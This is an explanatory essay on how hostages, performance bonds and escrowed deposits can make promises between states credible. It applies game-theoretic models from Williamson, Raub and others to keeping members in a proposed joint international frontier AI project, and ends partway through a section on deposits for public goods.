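# Hostages, bonds and escrowed deposits as security for agreements between states

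## Why a state's promise may need security

Security for an agreement is something of value that a party hands over, or leaves exposed to seizure, and loses if it breaks its promise. Tenants, borrowers and builders routinely provide it. Governments have done so too, because a government that breaks a treaty seldom faces a court that can make it pay. Over the centuries they have pledged people, territory, revenues, money and equipment.

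Security of this kind could matter for an agreement that governments have so far only discussed, to develop the most capable AI systems together in a joint frontier AI project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from a research organisation, describes such a project in detail. It uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do, more cheaply than they do. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with four countries that the chip industry depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). They would buy equity in the project and vote in proportion to it, with the United States holding 52 per cent, and would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its approval.

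If a joint AI project succeeds, one member may conclude that it would now do better alone. Its engineers will have learned how the training runs are put together, and some of the compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI systems) will be on its soil. If it can also get a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it can run the model without anyone's help. Forethought's proposal includes shared kill switches and splits the weights among the founders, so that the United States, the strongest member, could not simply take over the data centres once AGI existed.

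### The commitment problem

Both sides want the promise to be kept, but one will later gain by breaking it. The other side knows this, so it does not believe the promise. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem. The following example uses invented numbers to show how large the resulting loss can be. A group of partners must decide whether to admit another state to their project and share what they know with it.

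| What happens | Partners get | Newcomer gets |
|---|---|---|
| The partners refuse; each side works alone | 2 | 2 |
| The partners admit the newcomer, and it stays | 5 | 5 |
| The partners admit the newcomer, and it leaves once it has learned enough | 1 | 8 |

Once admitted, the newcomer gets 5 from staying and 8 from leaving, whatever it promised on joining. Its partners can foresee this. They expect to end with 1 if they admit it, so they refuse, and both sides get 2 when both could have had 5. This can happen even if the newcomer fully intends to stay when it signs. Any security has to outweigh its gain of 3 from leaving.

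A government that has spent several years inside an AI project is in the same position as an employee whose firm has paid to train him. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) describes the employee's case. The training makes him more attractive to other firms, which can outbid the first one because they have no training costs to recover. A contract can oblige him to repay part of the cost if he quits early. He can also bind himself without a contract by buying a house near the office, since leaving would then mean moving again. Between states, however, a repayment clause would need a court to enforce it, and there may not be one.

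Few people would lend to a company that nobody could sue in court. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation, and Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explains that this right is really the power to make a promise. States mostly lack this power in their dealings with each other. Morrison (1994), in *Efficient Breach of International Agreements*, sees little chance that anyone will force a state to pay damages for breaking an agreement. States can write stronger enforcement into a treaty, as Scott and Stephan point out in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, but a great power can usually refuse such terms.

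The temptation to break a treaty often grows over its life. Morrison gives the example of an investment treaty under which foreigners build a copper mine. The investors perform first, by building it. The host country performs last, by not seizing it, and by then it already has the mine. An AI project would follow the same order, because members would receive knowledge early but have a duty to remain for years afterwards. Circumstances can also change. In another of Morrison's examples, a treaty promises a state $10 billion in benefits at the signing, but the benefits shrink to $5 billion before the state has done its part, which costs $7 billion. Without some penalty, the state walks away from a deal it accepted in good faith. A member of an AI project could also profit without leaving, because a believable threat to leave may win it concessions from the others.

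Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argues that states can end up fighting even though both would prefer some settlement, because one of them would have reason to break it later. A forum essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies this argument to AI and claims that such commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

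Most treaties have no deposit behind them, yet many hold. The usual explanation is that states deal with each other repeatedly. Fearon sets out the standard account in a later article, *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation*. Institutions make dealings regular and help members watch each other, so each can answer cheating with cheating, and all of them know this. Schelling adds that the parties can create repetition by dividing a large exchange into small ones. If two people each agree to give the Red Cross a million dollars on condition that the other does too, both will be tempted to let the other go first. If they give in small instalments, neither ever risks more than one instalment. Morrison also thinks that informal sanctions deter wasteful breaches of treaties reasonably well. Scott and Stephan cite some evidence from private contracts that heavy outside enforcement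 can make people less willing to cooperate voluntarily, so adding security to an agreement that would have held anyway could do harm.

The case for security is strongest when the prospect of later punishment is not enough to stop a state from cheating. Raub describes a "golden opportunity", a single chance to cheat that is attractive enough to outweigh that prospect. Leaving a joint frontier AI project at the right moment might be one, because a state that expects its departure to put it far ahead of its former partners has little reason to care whether they will deal with it again. Dividing the project into instalments helps only as long as no single instalment contains what would make leaving worthwhile.

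### Hostages, bonds, deposits and escrow

Schelling gives the best-known illustration of how security works. A kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his prisoner, but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but the promise is worthless because he will have every reason to talk once he is free. Both therefore look for a way to bind him. If the prisoner has ever done something that would expose him to blackmail, he can confess it. Otherwise, he can do such a thing in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper can then release him, because he can reveal the secret if the prisoner talks.

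In this story, the party who gives the security benefits from doing so, because nobody would accept his word without it. But it also leaves him dependent on a criminal's discretion. Schelling remarks in a footnote that parties to an agreement once exchanged hostages. Economists after him use "hostage" for anything of value, whether a person, a secret or a sum of money, that a party hands over or exposes and loses if it breaks its promise.

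Most of the other terms come from building contracts. A city that hires a contractor to build a school may worry that the firm will quit halfway and that a replacement will be more expensive. Before work starts, the contractor buys a performance bond from an insurer or a bank. This is a sum pledged in advance, often through a guarantor, that goes to the client if the promised work is not done. In the United States, the Miller Act of 1935 requires prime contractors on many federal construction jobs to post a performance bond, along with a payment bond that protects their subcontractors and suppliers. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing code, normally sets the payment bond at 100 per cent of the contract price.

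A contractor can post a bond that large because it does not hand over the money. It pays a fee to a guarantor, which backs the bond and expects to recover from the contractor anything it has to pay out. Clients who hold actual cash hold much smaller sums. Many keep back part of each payment, typically about 5 per cent, as security against bad work. They release half of it on completion and the rest when the period for repairing defects ends, often a year later. This retained money is close to a deposit, which is money or assets that are handed over at the start, or kept out of the owner's reach, and returned only if the promise is kept.

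Governments would find it hard to get a third party to guarantee their promises unless they set assets aside. An insurer will guarantee a builder's work because it has more money than the builder and can sue to recover what it pays out. Few institutions have more money than the United States or Japan, and none could count on recovering a loss from either against its will. A bond for a large state therefore tends to become a deposit, with real assets set aside.

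The party that holds those assets is the custodian. In escrow, a neutral third party holds the deposit and releases it on agreed conditions. Forfeiture means losing the deposit after a breach, whether it passes to the injured parties or the custodian destroys it. How well the security works depends heavily on the custodian, as an example from Schelling shows. A man would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000, so he bets a third party $5,000 that he will not go higher. This works until the seller offers the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Schelling's remedy is a custodian whom the seller cannot reach, or one whose business depends on never renegotiating. Partners in an AI project would face the same weakness after a state left. They might want that state's cooperation on something else, and every state the custodian acts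 for might then ask it for leniency.

The rules can also make the security too easy to claim. Some European bank guarantees pay out on the client's own statement of claim, even if the contractor doesn't agree that he has failed. This makes forfeiture quick and nearly certain, but it exposes the contractor to false claims. A government with billions in escrow would want protection against such claims.

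Commercial security also differs in its aim from what an AI project would need, because it mostly exists to compensate the injured party. For example, a builder posts a bid bond when tendering for a job. If he wins and then refuses to sign, the bond covers the gap between his price and the next one. English and American courts generally will not enforce a penalty clause that exceeds the real damage, and this rule reflects the idea that some breaches do good. In Morrison's example, a seller has agreed to supply a machine for $100 that cost him $80 to make, and a second buyer offers $130. The first buyer would have earned $110 from the machine, so he loses $10 if the seller breaks the contract. The seller can pay him that $10 and keep $20 of the extra $30, so nobody ends up worse off.

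Partners in a frontier AI project would probably rather prevent a member from breaking the agreement than be compensated afterward. In the example above, the newcomer gains 3 by leaving while the partners lose 4, and in a real case the partners might also lose their safety, which no payment could make up for. The size of the security therefore has to be based on the leaving state's gain. Rules of thumb from the building trade give little guidance, because they are based on the client's loss.

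### Contracting without a state

*Contract Law and the State of Nature* (Kronman 1985) borrows the term "state of nature" from political philosophy for a setting in which nobody enforces contracts. The simplest remedy there, for which Morrison cites Kronman, is for both sides to perform at the same moment so that neither goes first. This suits a prisoner exchange, but not a promise to stay in an organisation for fifteen years, which a state cannot perform in a single moment.

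When simultaneous exchange fails, the parties can use hostages, collateral, hand-tying or union. A hostage differs from collateral in what it is worth to the holder. The prisoner's secret works as a hostage because losing control of it would hurt him, even if the kidnapper has no use for it. Collateral is an asset the holder can keep or sell, so it compensates him as well as restraining the other side. Raub distinguishes these two effects. If the newcomer in the example forfeits a deposit of 4 and the money goes to the partners, they end with 5, the same as if the newcomer had stayed. If the custodian destroys the deposit, they end with 1, but the newcomer's incentive to stay is the same in both cases.

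Hand-tying takes away a party's ability to break the promise. Schelling imagines two countries that want to keep an island out of military use and have to make it useless to do so. A state that closed its national AI programme on joining the common one would similarly tie its hands, at least until it could rebuild. Union merges the parties' interests so closely that cheating hurts the cheater, as when competing firms that cannot legally fix prices swap shares instead. The common equity in Forethought's proposal aligns members' interests a little, but far less than a merger would, and the loss of dividends may not deter a member that can leave with a working model.

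A deposit in escrow is a form of collateral. It appeals to governments because it requires less of them than the alternatives do. No state has to give up its own programme or merge with another, and everyone can see how much is at stake.

### What a deposit has to achieve

To deter a state from leaving, a deposit of any form must be large enough that the state's expected loss is at least as large as its gain from leaving. In the example the gain is 3, so a deposit of 3 is enough if the newcomer is sure to lose it. If the newcomer thinks it has an even chance of getting its money back after leaving, the deposit has to be 6.

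A hostage may fail to secure a promise if the giver doesn't value the hostage enough or the holder is unwilling to carry out the threat. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* retells a twelfth-century example of both. King Stephen of England withdrew his army from a siege after John Marshal made him a promise and gave his second son, William, as hostage. John used the time to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen returned and threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he still had another son, and "the hammer and anvil with which to forge more sons". Friedman thinks Stephen had overestimated how much John valued the hostage. Stephen had also overestimated his own willingness to carry out the threat. He could not bring himself to execute a child, and William lived.

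Asking for a larger deposit may violate the participation condition, which says that a state will join only if membership is worth at least what it costs to post the deposit. That cost is less than the deposit's face value, because a state that keeps its promise gets the money back. The cost comes from doing without the money for years and from the risk of losing it through a false accusation or a custodian who changes sides. In the example, membership is worth 3 more to the newcomer than going alone. If tying up a deposit of 6 for the life of the project costs the newcomer more than 3, it will stay out, and the partners will lose a member they wanted to keep.

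For an AI project, the gap between the two conditions depends mainly on what a state could do with frontier AI outside the project, and people's estimates of that differ by many orders of magnitude. If a departing member would gain a few years of commercial advantage, a large but ordinary deposit might be enough to keep it in. If it expected a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival and keep doing so, it might be willing to lose any sum, and might be able to take its deposit back by force. Between these extremes, there may or may not be a deposit that governments could afford, that their parliaments would approve, and that a state about to leave would still mind losing.

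## Theory: how a hostage makes a promise credible

A hostage changes the incentives of both the party that gives it and the party that holds it. Economists first worked through both effects for contracts between firms. Williamson set out the best-known model in *Credible Commitments* (1983) and reworked it in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). At the time, lawyers and economists mostly assumed that courts enforce promises knowledgeably and cheaply, so they had little reason to study how firms secure promises themselves. They knew more about threats, such as an investment meant to keep a rival out of a firm's market. Williamson asked how a firm can make a believable promise to a partner.

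### An order that the buyer may cancel

A buyer orders one unit of a product and decides whether to take it once he knows what it is worth to him, which could be anything from $0 to $100 with equal probability. The supplier can make the unit for $60 with general-purpose equipment, which he can also use for other work. Specialised equipment lowers that cost to $20, but he must first invest $15 that he cannot recover by using the equipment elsewhere. The dollar figures are illustrative, and Williamson uses the symbols v1 for the $60, k for the $15 and v2 for the $20.

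A single firm that owned both businesses would buy the specialised equipment, produce whenever the product turned out to be worth more than $20, and expect to gain $17. Separate firms do worse if the buyer can cancel for free. The supplier has to recover his $15 from the orders that go through, and the lowest price that lets him break even is $50. At that price the buyer cancels half the time. In many of those cases the product is worth $30 or $40 to the buyer and would cost $20 to make, so a profitable trade is lost.

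Now suppose the buyer posts a hostage of $15, which the supplier keeps if the buyer cancels. The supplier's investment is safe, so he can lower the price to $35. A buyer who values the product at only $25 will still take it, because he loses $10 by buying it and $15 by cancelling. He cancels only when the product is worth less than $20 to him, as the single firm would.

| Arrangement | Price | Buyer takes the product if it is worth more than | Buyer's expected gain |
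|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose equipment | $60 | $60 | $8.00 |
| Specialised equipment, no hostage | $50 | $50 | $12.50 |
| Specialised equipment, $15 hostage that the supplier can keep | $35 | $20 | $17.00 |
| Specialised equipment, $15 hostage that is worthless to the supplier | $40 | $25 | $13.13 |

The supplier breaks even in every row, because Williamson assumes that many suppliers compete for the order. He writes h for what the hostage is worth to the buyer and α for the fraction of that value that reaches the supplier. The separate firms do as well as the single firm when h = k and α = 1, meaning that the hostage is worth as much to the buyer as the supplier has sunk in specialised equipment (k), and the supplier receives that full value. Money seems ideal, since it is worth the same to both.

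The buyer posts the hostage voluntarily. After signing, he would prefer to have posted a smaller one, but a supplier who foresaw a smaller hostage would have charged him more.

The hostage also leaves the buyer free to cancel, but if he does, he forfeits an amount equal to the supplier's loss. He cancels in the one case in five where the product is not worth making. The forfeit works like the damages in Morrison's example of a seller who breaks one contract to accept a better offer.

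### Screening before the contract and bonding after it

A hostage can screen parties before a contract is made or bond them afterwards. A supplier who can't tell reliable customers from unreliable ones may ask all of them for a hostage, expecting only the reliable ones to agree. Once the contract is made, a hostage can bond a party by making it worse off if it breaks its word. Williamson focuses mainly on bonding.

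A joint AI project would need bonding too, because screening only catches governments that already expect to leave. A newcomer that meant to stay when it signed would pass any screen and still be tempted to leave a few years later, perhaps under different ministers.

### The holder's temptation

In the example, an honest supplier has no reason to want a cancellation, because he earns $15 above his production cost if the buyer takes the product and collects $15 if the buyer cancels. But if he claimed to have spent $15 on special equipment and really spent $5, he would come out $10 ahead after a cancellation without having to deliver.

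The supplier can bring one about without openly breaking the contract, for example by withholding information that the buyer needs or by doing only the minimum when the work calls for real cooperation. Such conduct is hard to detect and harder to prove. Williamson takes these methods from Clarkson, Miller and Muris, who used them to explain why courts sometimes refuse to enforce agreed damages. He thinks the danger is especially great when the supplier can keep the specialised equipment and use it to enter the buyer's business.

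Partners in an AI project would be in a similar position, since they would keep the project after a member left. If they also collected that member's deposit, they could profit from making membership unpleasant, for instance by delaying the member's access to new models or giving its engineers minor work.

The partners' temptation to drive a member out depends on how its deposit compares with what they would lose. In the earlier example, a forfeited deposit of 4 exactly made up their loss. But a newcomer that saw an even chance of getting its money back had to post 6, and partners who knew that the custodian would certainly pay them could then end with 7 instead of 5 by driving it out. Williamson's rule avoids this problem because it sets the hostage equal to the holder's loss. A deposit that has to match the leaver's gain may be much larger, so a deposit that keeps a strongly tempted member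 from leaving could also make its partners want it gone.

The remedy people usually remember from Williamson is that a king who loves two daughters equally and has to give one as a hostage should send the ugly one. He would suffer as much from losing her, but her captor would have less reason to keep her. In the model's terms, α is zero. Williamson recommends this only for screening, where all that matters is whether the giver is willing to risk the loss. In the table's last row, where the hostage has to serve as a bond, the supplier gets no compensation for a cancelled order, so he raises the price to $40, and the buyer loses almost everything he gained by posting the hostage.

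That cost arises because buyers in the model cancel one time in four in this example, and each cancellation destroys something worth $15. If a deposit deters every state from leaving, nothing is destroyed. Partners in an AI project could therefore agree, at little expected cost, that a forfeited deposit will be destroyed or given to charity. The remaining members would go uncompensated in the rare case of a departure, but they would have no financial reason to provoke one.

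Disputes over a hostage can arise even when both sides act in good faith. Alchian and Woodward (1988), reviewing Williamson's book in *The Firm Is Dead; Long Live the Firm*, point out that honest people can disagree about what happened, or about what they would have agreed had they foreseen it. No contract covers everything, and long-term contracts leave more uncovered. Williamson quotes a 32-year coal supply agreement between the Nevada Power Company and a trading firm that provides for such gaps. If unforeseen events make its terms unfair to one side, both must try to correct them within 60 days, after which the question goes to arbitration. An agreement on frontier AI would leave far more open, and a member that wanted its deposit back could argue over each gap.

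A buyer can avoid tempting the holder by giving security that the holder cannot take. He might invest in sales and service facilities that are useful only for this product. These lower his costs of handling it, so he will take deliveries that he would otherwise refuse, and the supplier can offer him a better price. An employee who buys a house near the office gives similar security, since his employer gains nothing if he has to sell it. But security of this kind is incomplete, because the supplier still gets no payment when an order falls through and so has to charge more than he would with a full hostage.

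### Hostages that never change hands

Two firms can each put something at risk by depending on each other. In Williamson's example, a specialised product sells for 2 and costs 1 to make once the equipment is in place. When delivery is due, the product may be worth 4 to the buyer, slightly less than 2 (say 1.9), or nothing. If trade runs in only one direction, the buyer gains 2 when the product is worth 4. When it is worth 1.9, he refuses delivery because he would lose 0.1, even though that is almost twice what the product costs to make.

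Now suppose each firm also sells to the other on the same terms, and ending one sale ends the other. A firm that refuses delivery then also loses a sale that brings it a profit of 1. Continuing is worth 3 to each firm in the first case, 0.9 in the second and minus 1 in the third, so both firms continue in the first two cases and stop in the third, which is the efficient result. Neither firm has given the other a bond or anything else to seize. If the arrangement breaks down, each keeps its own equipment, which has lost much of its value.

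Oil companies in Canada had arrangements like this. Imperial supplied Shell in the Maritime provinces, and Shell supplied Imperial in Montreal. In 1972 Imperial objected that Shell was growing too fast in the Maritimes. It renewed the agreement only with a price penalty for growth above normal rates and a condition that Shell would not generally buy from anyone else for that region. A Canadian government inquiry concluded that the oil companies were using such terms to restrict competition. Williamson suggests the terms may have served to keep the two companies dependent on each other, since Shell could have walked away if it could buy elsewhere or grew enough to justify its own plant. The documents fit either reading, and he accepts that an exchange could serve both purposes. A rule against training frontier models outside a joint project, as in Forethought's proposal, would also serve both,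 keeping members dependent on one another and protecting the strongest member from competition.

The two sides need roughly equal amounts at stake. If one firm used general-purpose equipment, it would sometimes want to cancel when the other wanted to carry on. The balance can also change after signing. A firm running near full capacity loses little if its partner leaves, while one with idle plant loses a lot.

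The members of an AI project would start out unequal. Alchian and Woodward recall an example from the nineteenth-century economist Alfred Marshall, in which an owner builds a steel mill next to a power company because he expects cheap electricity. Once the mill is built, the power company can raise its prices, and the mill will keep buying as long as it covers its running costs. A government that helped pay for data centres on American soil would be in the mill's position. Whatever deposits the treaty required, that government would already have given the United States a hostage.

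### The hostage game

Williamson's buyer cancels because the product has disappointed him, whereas a state tempted to leave an AI project would more likely do so because the project had succeeded. Raub's model is closer to the state's situation, since it concerns a party that gains by betraying a partner who has trusted it.

He starts from the Trust Game, in which one player, the trustor, decides whether to trust another, the trustee. If she does, he decides whether to honour her trust or abuse it. In the earlier example, the newcomer is the trustee, and its payoffs are T2 = 8 for leaving and R2 = 5 for staying. Game theorists solve such games by working backwards from the last move, as the partners did when they foresaw that the newcomer would leave. The game has only one subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning a set of plans in which every move is the player's best one when he has to make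 it, and in it the partners refuse the newcomer. In such an equilibrium, nobody relies on a promise that the other player would not want to keep.

Raub then adds an opening move in which the trustee can post a hostage that he values at K2 and loses only if he abuses trust. If K2 is greater than T2 − R2, here 8 − 5 = 3, the game has an equilibrium in which the trustee posts the hostage, the trustor trusts him, and he honours her trust. A hostage of 4 would therefore keep the newcomer in. The partners can foresee this, so they admit a newcomer that posts one. The newcomer can foresee being admitted, so it posts the hostage, which raises its payoff from 2 to 5. The partners' refusal of a newcomer that posted nothing would be credible, because refusing would then be in their interest.

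This simple game leaves out much. It implies, for example, that the trustee would willingly post a hostage of any size, since he never expects to lose it. Raub (2004) built a fuller model that adds four complications.

A party that keeps its promise may still lose its hostage through bad luck, as when the employee whose firm has trained him falls ill and has to leave. This risk limits how much a party will post. Suppose the newcomer faces a one-in-ten chance of losing its deposit even if it keeps its promise. Leaving aside any harm that the bad luck does to the project itself, a deposit must now be at least 3.3 to keep the newcomer in, and it will refuse to post more than 30. The range of workable deposits narrows as mistakes become more common. At even odds, only a deposit of exactly 6 would satisfy both requirements, and if mistakes are any more likely than that, no deposit will. Accurate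 judgements about who has broken the agreement are therefore as necessary as a large deposit.

Compensation matters more when agreements often fail through bad luck. If such failures are rare, the trustor can rely on the hostage to control the trustee's behaviour and need not care what it is worth to her. If they are common, she will trust him only if she can keep something she values when they happen. This limits the ugly-princess solution, since a hostage that is worthless to her cannot compensate her for a failure that nobody intended.

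Posting a hostage also has transaction costs beyond the expense of tying up the asset, which the participation condition already includes. The trustee may have to pay lawyers, and he loses bargaining power with anyone who might have made him a better offer.

In the fuller model a hostage can also act as a signal. Some trustees have no opportunity to betray, but the trustor can't tell which ones. Posting a hostage is informative only if the reliable type gives up less by doing so than the unreliable type. Buying a house near the office is a good signal because an employee gives up bargaining power by doing so only if he expects outside offers. Cash in escrow would be a weaker signal from a government, because tying up a billion dollars costs a government that plans to leave the agreement about as much as one that does not. Giving up a national AI programme would be a stronger signal, since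 a government that hoped to develop AI on its own would lose the most.

Raub also mentions an effect that his models leave out. A trustor may see the offer of a hostage as a kindness and want to repay it by trusting, and a trustee who has offered one may want to act consistently with his offer. If so, even a small hostage could help. Experiments can test this, as discussed in the section on laboratory evidence.

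A study note on Williamson's article, from a reading list for a field exam, rejects its argument because the holder's behaviour also needs explaining. At the end of the game, the holder will keep, return or destroy the hostage, whichever suits it best. If the holder would rather not return the hostage, the giver should never have handed it over, and if the holder would rather not carry out the forfeiture, the hostage deters nothing. King Stephen's threat against John Marshal's son failed because Stephen was unwilling to carry it out.

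The objection identifies an assumption in the models without refuting them. In Raub's game, a rule makes the trustee lose the hostage if he abuses trust, and nobody has to decide to enforce it. In work with Jeroen Weesie, he calls such rules hostage institutions. They determine when a party loses its hostage, what then happens to the hostage, and who pays the transaction costs. Raub and Weesie extended the analysis to other kinds of cooperation problem and other sets of rules, but the rules still come from outside the game. An employer and an employee can take the rules for their contract from the law, whereas states would have to create the rules and then have reason to believe that the custodian would follow them.

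### From firms to governments

The most direct application to agreements between states concerns trade. Beth and Robert Yarbrough published an article in 1986 on reciprocity, bilateralism and economic "hostages" in self-enforcing trade agreements. Their *Cooperation and Governance in International Trade* (1992) offered a general theory. Governments have opened their markets on their own, in pairs, in small groups and through worldwide negotiations. Scholars had argued about which way was best but had given little attention to why governments chose one or another. Yarbrough and Yarbrough treat these forms as different governance structures, Williamson's term for the arrangements that keep a contract working after the parties sign it.

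Export industries can serve as hostages between states. For example, farmers in one country might plant crops for a neighbour's market while the neighbour's factories tool up to sell machinery in return. If either government closes its border, the other can do the same, leaving the first government's exporters with fields or machines they cannot easily put to other uses. This is the two-way trade from the previous example, with export industries in place of specialised equipment. Neither government needs a custodian, because each one's hostage stays at home. However, the survival of trade agreements is only weak evidence for the theory, since governments may also keep their markets open because cheap imports benefit them.

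Several of Williamson's assumptions are harder to defend when the parties are governments. He describes contracts without courts as a useful simplification, and adds that real firms bargain in the shadow of the law. Firms can still go to court as a last resort, which protects a weaker firm from a stronger one that would take what it wants. Hobbes thought covenants could not hold without a coercive power above the parties, and a government dealing with a stronger one has no such power to appeal to.

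Those who still expect states to cooperate reply that cooperation does not have to be imposed from above. According to *Reciprocity in international relations* (1986), governments that recognise no common authority still cooperate to a limited extent, but whatever makes them do so has to be compatible with sovereignty and self-help. Reciprocal hostages easily meet this condition because each government keeps its own assets. A deposit with a custodian works as security only if the depositor cannot simply take it back, which means giving up some sovereignty.

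Williamson assumes that suppliers compete, but he notes that his main results survive if they earn a profit, so a project with few possible partners could still use a hostage to bind its members. He does rely on competition when he plays down the danger that a supplier will lie about its investment and seize the bond, because a buyer who hears that a supplier cheats can go elsewhere. A state that wants to join the leading AI project may have no alternative, which would leave it more exposed to this danger.

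Williamson's account of franchising suggests a partial answer. A franchisor often requires the people who run its outlets to invest in assets they would lose if expelled, which makes cheating on quality unprofitable. Williamson imagines that the founder sold all the outlets outright and kept no stake. The owners would soon find that each could save money by lowering quality while the others shared the damage to the brand. They would have good reason to hire someone to police them all and to require a hostage from each, so terms that look imposed by a powerful company are ones the owners might choose themselves. States could similarly set up a custodian, with every founder posting a deposit under the same rules. That would work better for founders of similar size than for a group in which one member holds 52 per cent of the votes.

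Half-hearted participation is also harder to detect than a cancelled order. Alchian and Woodward call a resource "plastic" if its user has many legitimate choices about what to do with it, and they argue that plastic resources are prone to abuse where monitoring is expensive. A steel plant allows few such choices, while a drug laboratory allows many, as does AI research. A member could keep its best engineers at home or hold back its best ideas without formally leaving. If only a formal departure triggers forfeiture, the deposit does not deter this. If the custodian can also punish poor effort, it has to make the kind of judgement that leads to false accusations. A defender of deposits could reply that large training runs need data centres, which are more like steel plants, and that a rule about data centres would be easier to apply than a rule about effort.

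The stakes may be a greater problem than any of these. In Williamson's model, the most the buyer can save by cancelling is the price of the product, $35 in the example with the full hostage, and everyone knows it in advance. The gain from leaving a successful AI project has no such limit. Williamson's rule would set the deposit at what the partners had sunk into the project, and a member would then leave whenever leaving was worth more than that. Raub's condition requires a deposit greater than the gain, so the partners would have to estimate the gain before the project had succeeded.

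Finally, both models assume that whoever decides to break the promise also bears the loss. A buyer who forfeits $15 is $15 poorer, but a government that forfeits a deposit loses public money that a previous government may have paid in, and the leaders who decide to leave may never have counted on getting it back. Export industries are better hostages in this respect, because their owners and workers would know what they stood to lose and could complain to the government beforehand. Money in escrow has no such group to defend it unless the treaty creates one, for instance by paying the interest each year into a fund that voters would miss.

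## Theory: how large a deposit must be

In Raub's basic game, a trustee who abuses trust always loses his hostage. A government considering leaving an AI project would be less certain of losing its deposit, because the custodian might decide that the treaty did not cover the case, or the other members might prefer to settle. Two formulas, one for that uncertainty and one for the cost of posting a deposit, show when a workable deposit exists.

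### The smallest deposit that deters

Let G be a state's gain from leaving, meaning what it expects to get by leaving minus what it expects by staying, before counting the deposit. Let D be the deposit, and let q be the forfeiture probability, the chance that a state which leaves really loses its deposit. A state that stays gets D back. A state that leaves gains G and still has a chance of 1 − q of getting D back. Staying is at least as good as leaving when D ≥ G + (1 − q)D, which simplifies to the deterrence condition:

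qD ≥ G

Suppose that leaving is worth $100 billion to a member, and that it thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of losing its deposit. The deposit must be at least $125 billion, since 80 per cent of $125 billion is $100 billion. These figures are illustrative, and a later section looks at how large the gain could really be.

The state acts on its own estimate of q, so a custodian that would in fact stand firm will not deter it if it expects the custodian to give way. The partners therefore have to make clear in advance that the custodian will stand firm.

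*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) applies the same reasoning to corruption. One way for a government to keep its law enforcers from taking bribes is to monitor them and pay them well enough that they do not want to risk their jobs. If an officer can take a $10,000 bribe and has an even chance of losing his job over it, deterring him requires a job worth at least $20,000 more to him than his next best one. The government can recover the cost of high wages by charging each officer an entrance fee when he joins. The fee is in effect a deposit, which an honest officer earns back through his pay and a dishonest one may lose.

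Becker and Stigler solve their two-period model backward from the second period. In that period an officer has no later pay to lose, so his pay must include the whole premium. In the first period, the prospect of that premium already restrains him. A treaty deposit likewise must stay in place for as long as the temptation to leave lasts.

### The largest deposit a member will post

Let s be the yield that a state gives up each year on its deposit, w the yearly chance that it loses the deposit wrongly, and B what membership is worth to it each year, compared with going alone. The participation condition is then:

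B ≥ D(s + w)

If s and w are both 1 per cent, a deposit of $125 billion costs its owner $2.5 billion a year, half in lost yield and half in expected loss from wrongful forfeiture. A state that values membership at less than $2.5 billion a year will not join.

Together, the two conditions require a deposit of at least G/q and at most B/(s + w). Such a deposit exists only if G/q is no greater than B/(s + w), which with these figures means that the gain from leaving can be at most 40 times the yearly value of membership. If leaving were worth $1 trillion, the deposit would have to be at least $1.25 trillion, and membership would have to be worth at least $25 billion a year.

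The partners can also reduce the deposit they need by making membership more valuable, because this lowers G, the gain from leaving rather than staying. If they raise the value of staying by $20 billion, G falls to $80 billion and the deposit to $100 billion. More valuable membership also raises B, so states become more willing to post the deposit.

The risk of wrongful forfeiture also raises the deposit needed to deter a member from leaving, as in Raub's fuller model. If that risk is 1 per cent a year, a member has about a 14 per cent chance of wrongly losing its deposit over a fifteen-year project. Leaving raises the chance of loss from 14 to 80 per cent, so only 66 per cent of the deposit works as a deterrent. The partners would then need a deposit of about $150 billion, which costs its owner $3 billion a year.

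### How readily the custodian should act

A custodian that is quick to find a breach will catch more states that have left, which raises q, but it will also punish more states that have done nothing wrong, which raises w. The table compares three invented custodians, again assuming a gain from leaving of $100 billion and a lost yield of 1 per cent.

| Custodian | Chance that a leaver loses its deposit (q) | Yearly chance of wrongful loss (w) | Deposit needed | Yearly cost to a loyal member |
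|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40% | 0.2% | $250 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Moderate | 80% | 1% | $125 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Quick | 95% | 3% | $105 billion | $4.2 billion |

The moderate custodian is the cheapest here. The quick custodian needs a slightly smaller deposit but makes three times as many mistakes. The cautious custodian rarely makes mistakes but requires members to tie up twice as much money.

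The best choice also depends on how the custodian invests the money. If the deposit earned as much in escrow as it would elsewhere, the cautious custodian would cost a member only $0.5 billion a year and the moderate one $1.25 billion. Members would then do better with a large deposit and a custodian that demands strong proof. Where tying up money is expensive, they do better with a smaller deposit, but have to accept more mistakes.

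If inspectors can see what is happening in members' data centres, the custodian can catch more real breaches without punishing more loyal members. Giving the custodian a share of whatever it keeps would be less useful than better evidence. Although it would pursue leavers harder, it would also gain from accusing loyal members. Becker and Stigler discuss a similar arrangement as their other method, in which enforcers become partners of the victims in claiming compensation.

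### Deposits for public goods

A public good, such as clean air, benefits everyone whether or not they helped pay for it, so each country is tempted to let the others pay. Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, propose a deposit scheme for such cases, with climate treaties in mind.

In a simple example, four countries each have 20 units of money and can spend up to 10 of them on cutting pollution. Every unit spent brings a benefit of 0.4 to each of the four, including the one that spent it. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If all contribute 10, each ends with 26 (20 − 10 + 16). But if one country contributes nothing while the others each contribute 10, it ends with 32.

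| What the other three do | Country contributes 10 | Country contributes nothing | Country contributes nothing and loses a deposit of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute 10 each | 26 | 32 | 25 |
| Contribute nothing | 14 | 20 | 13 |

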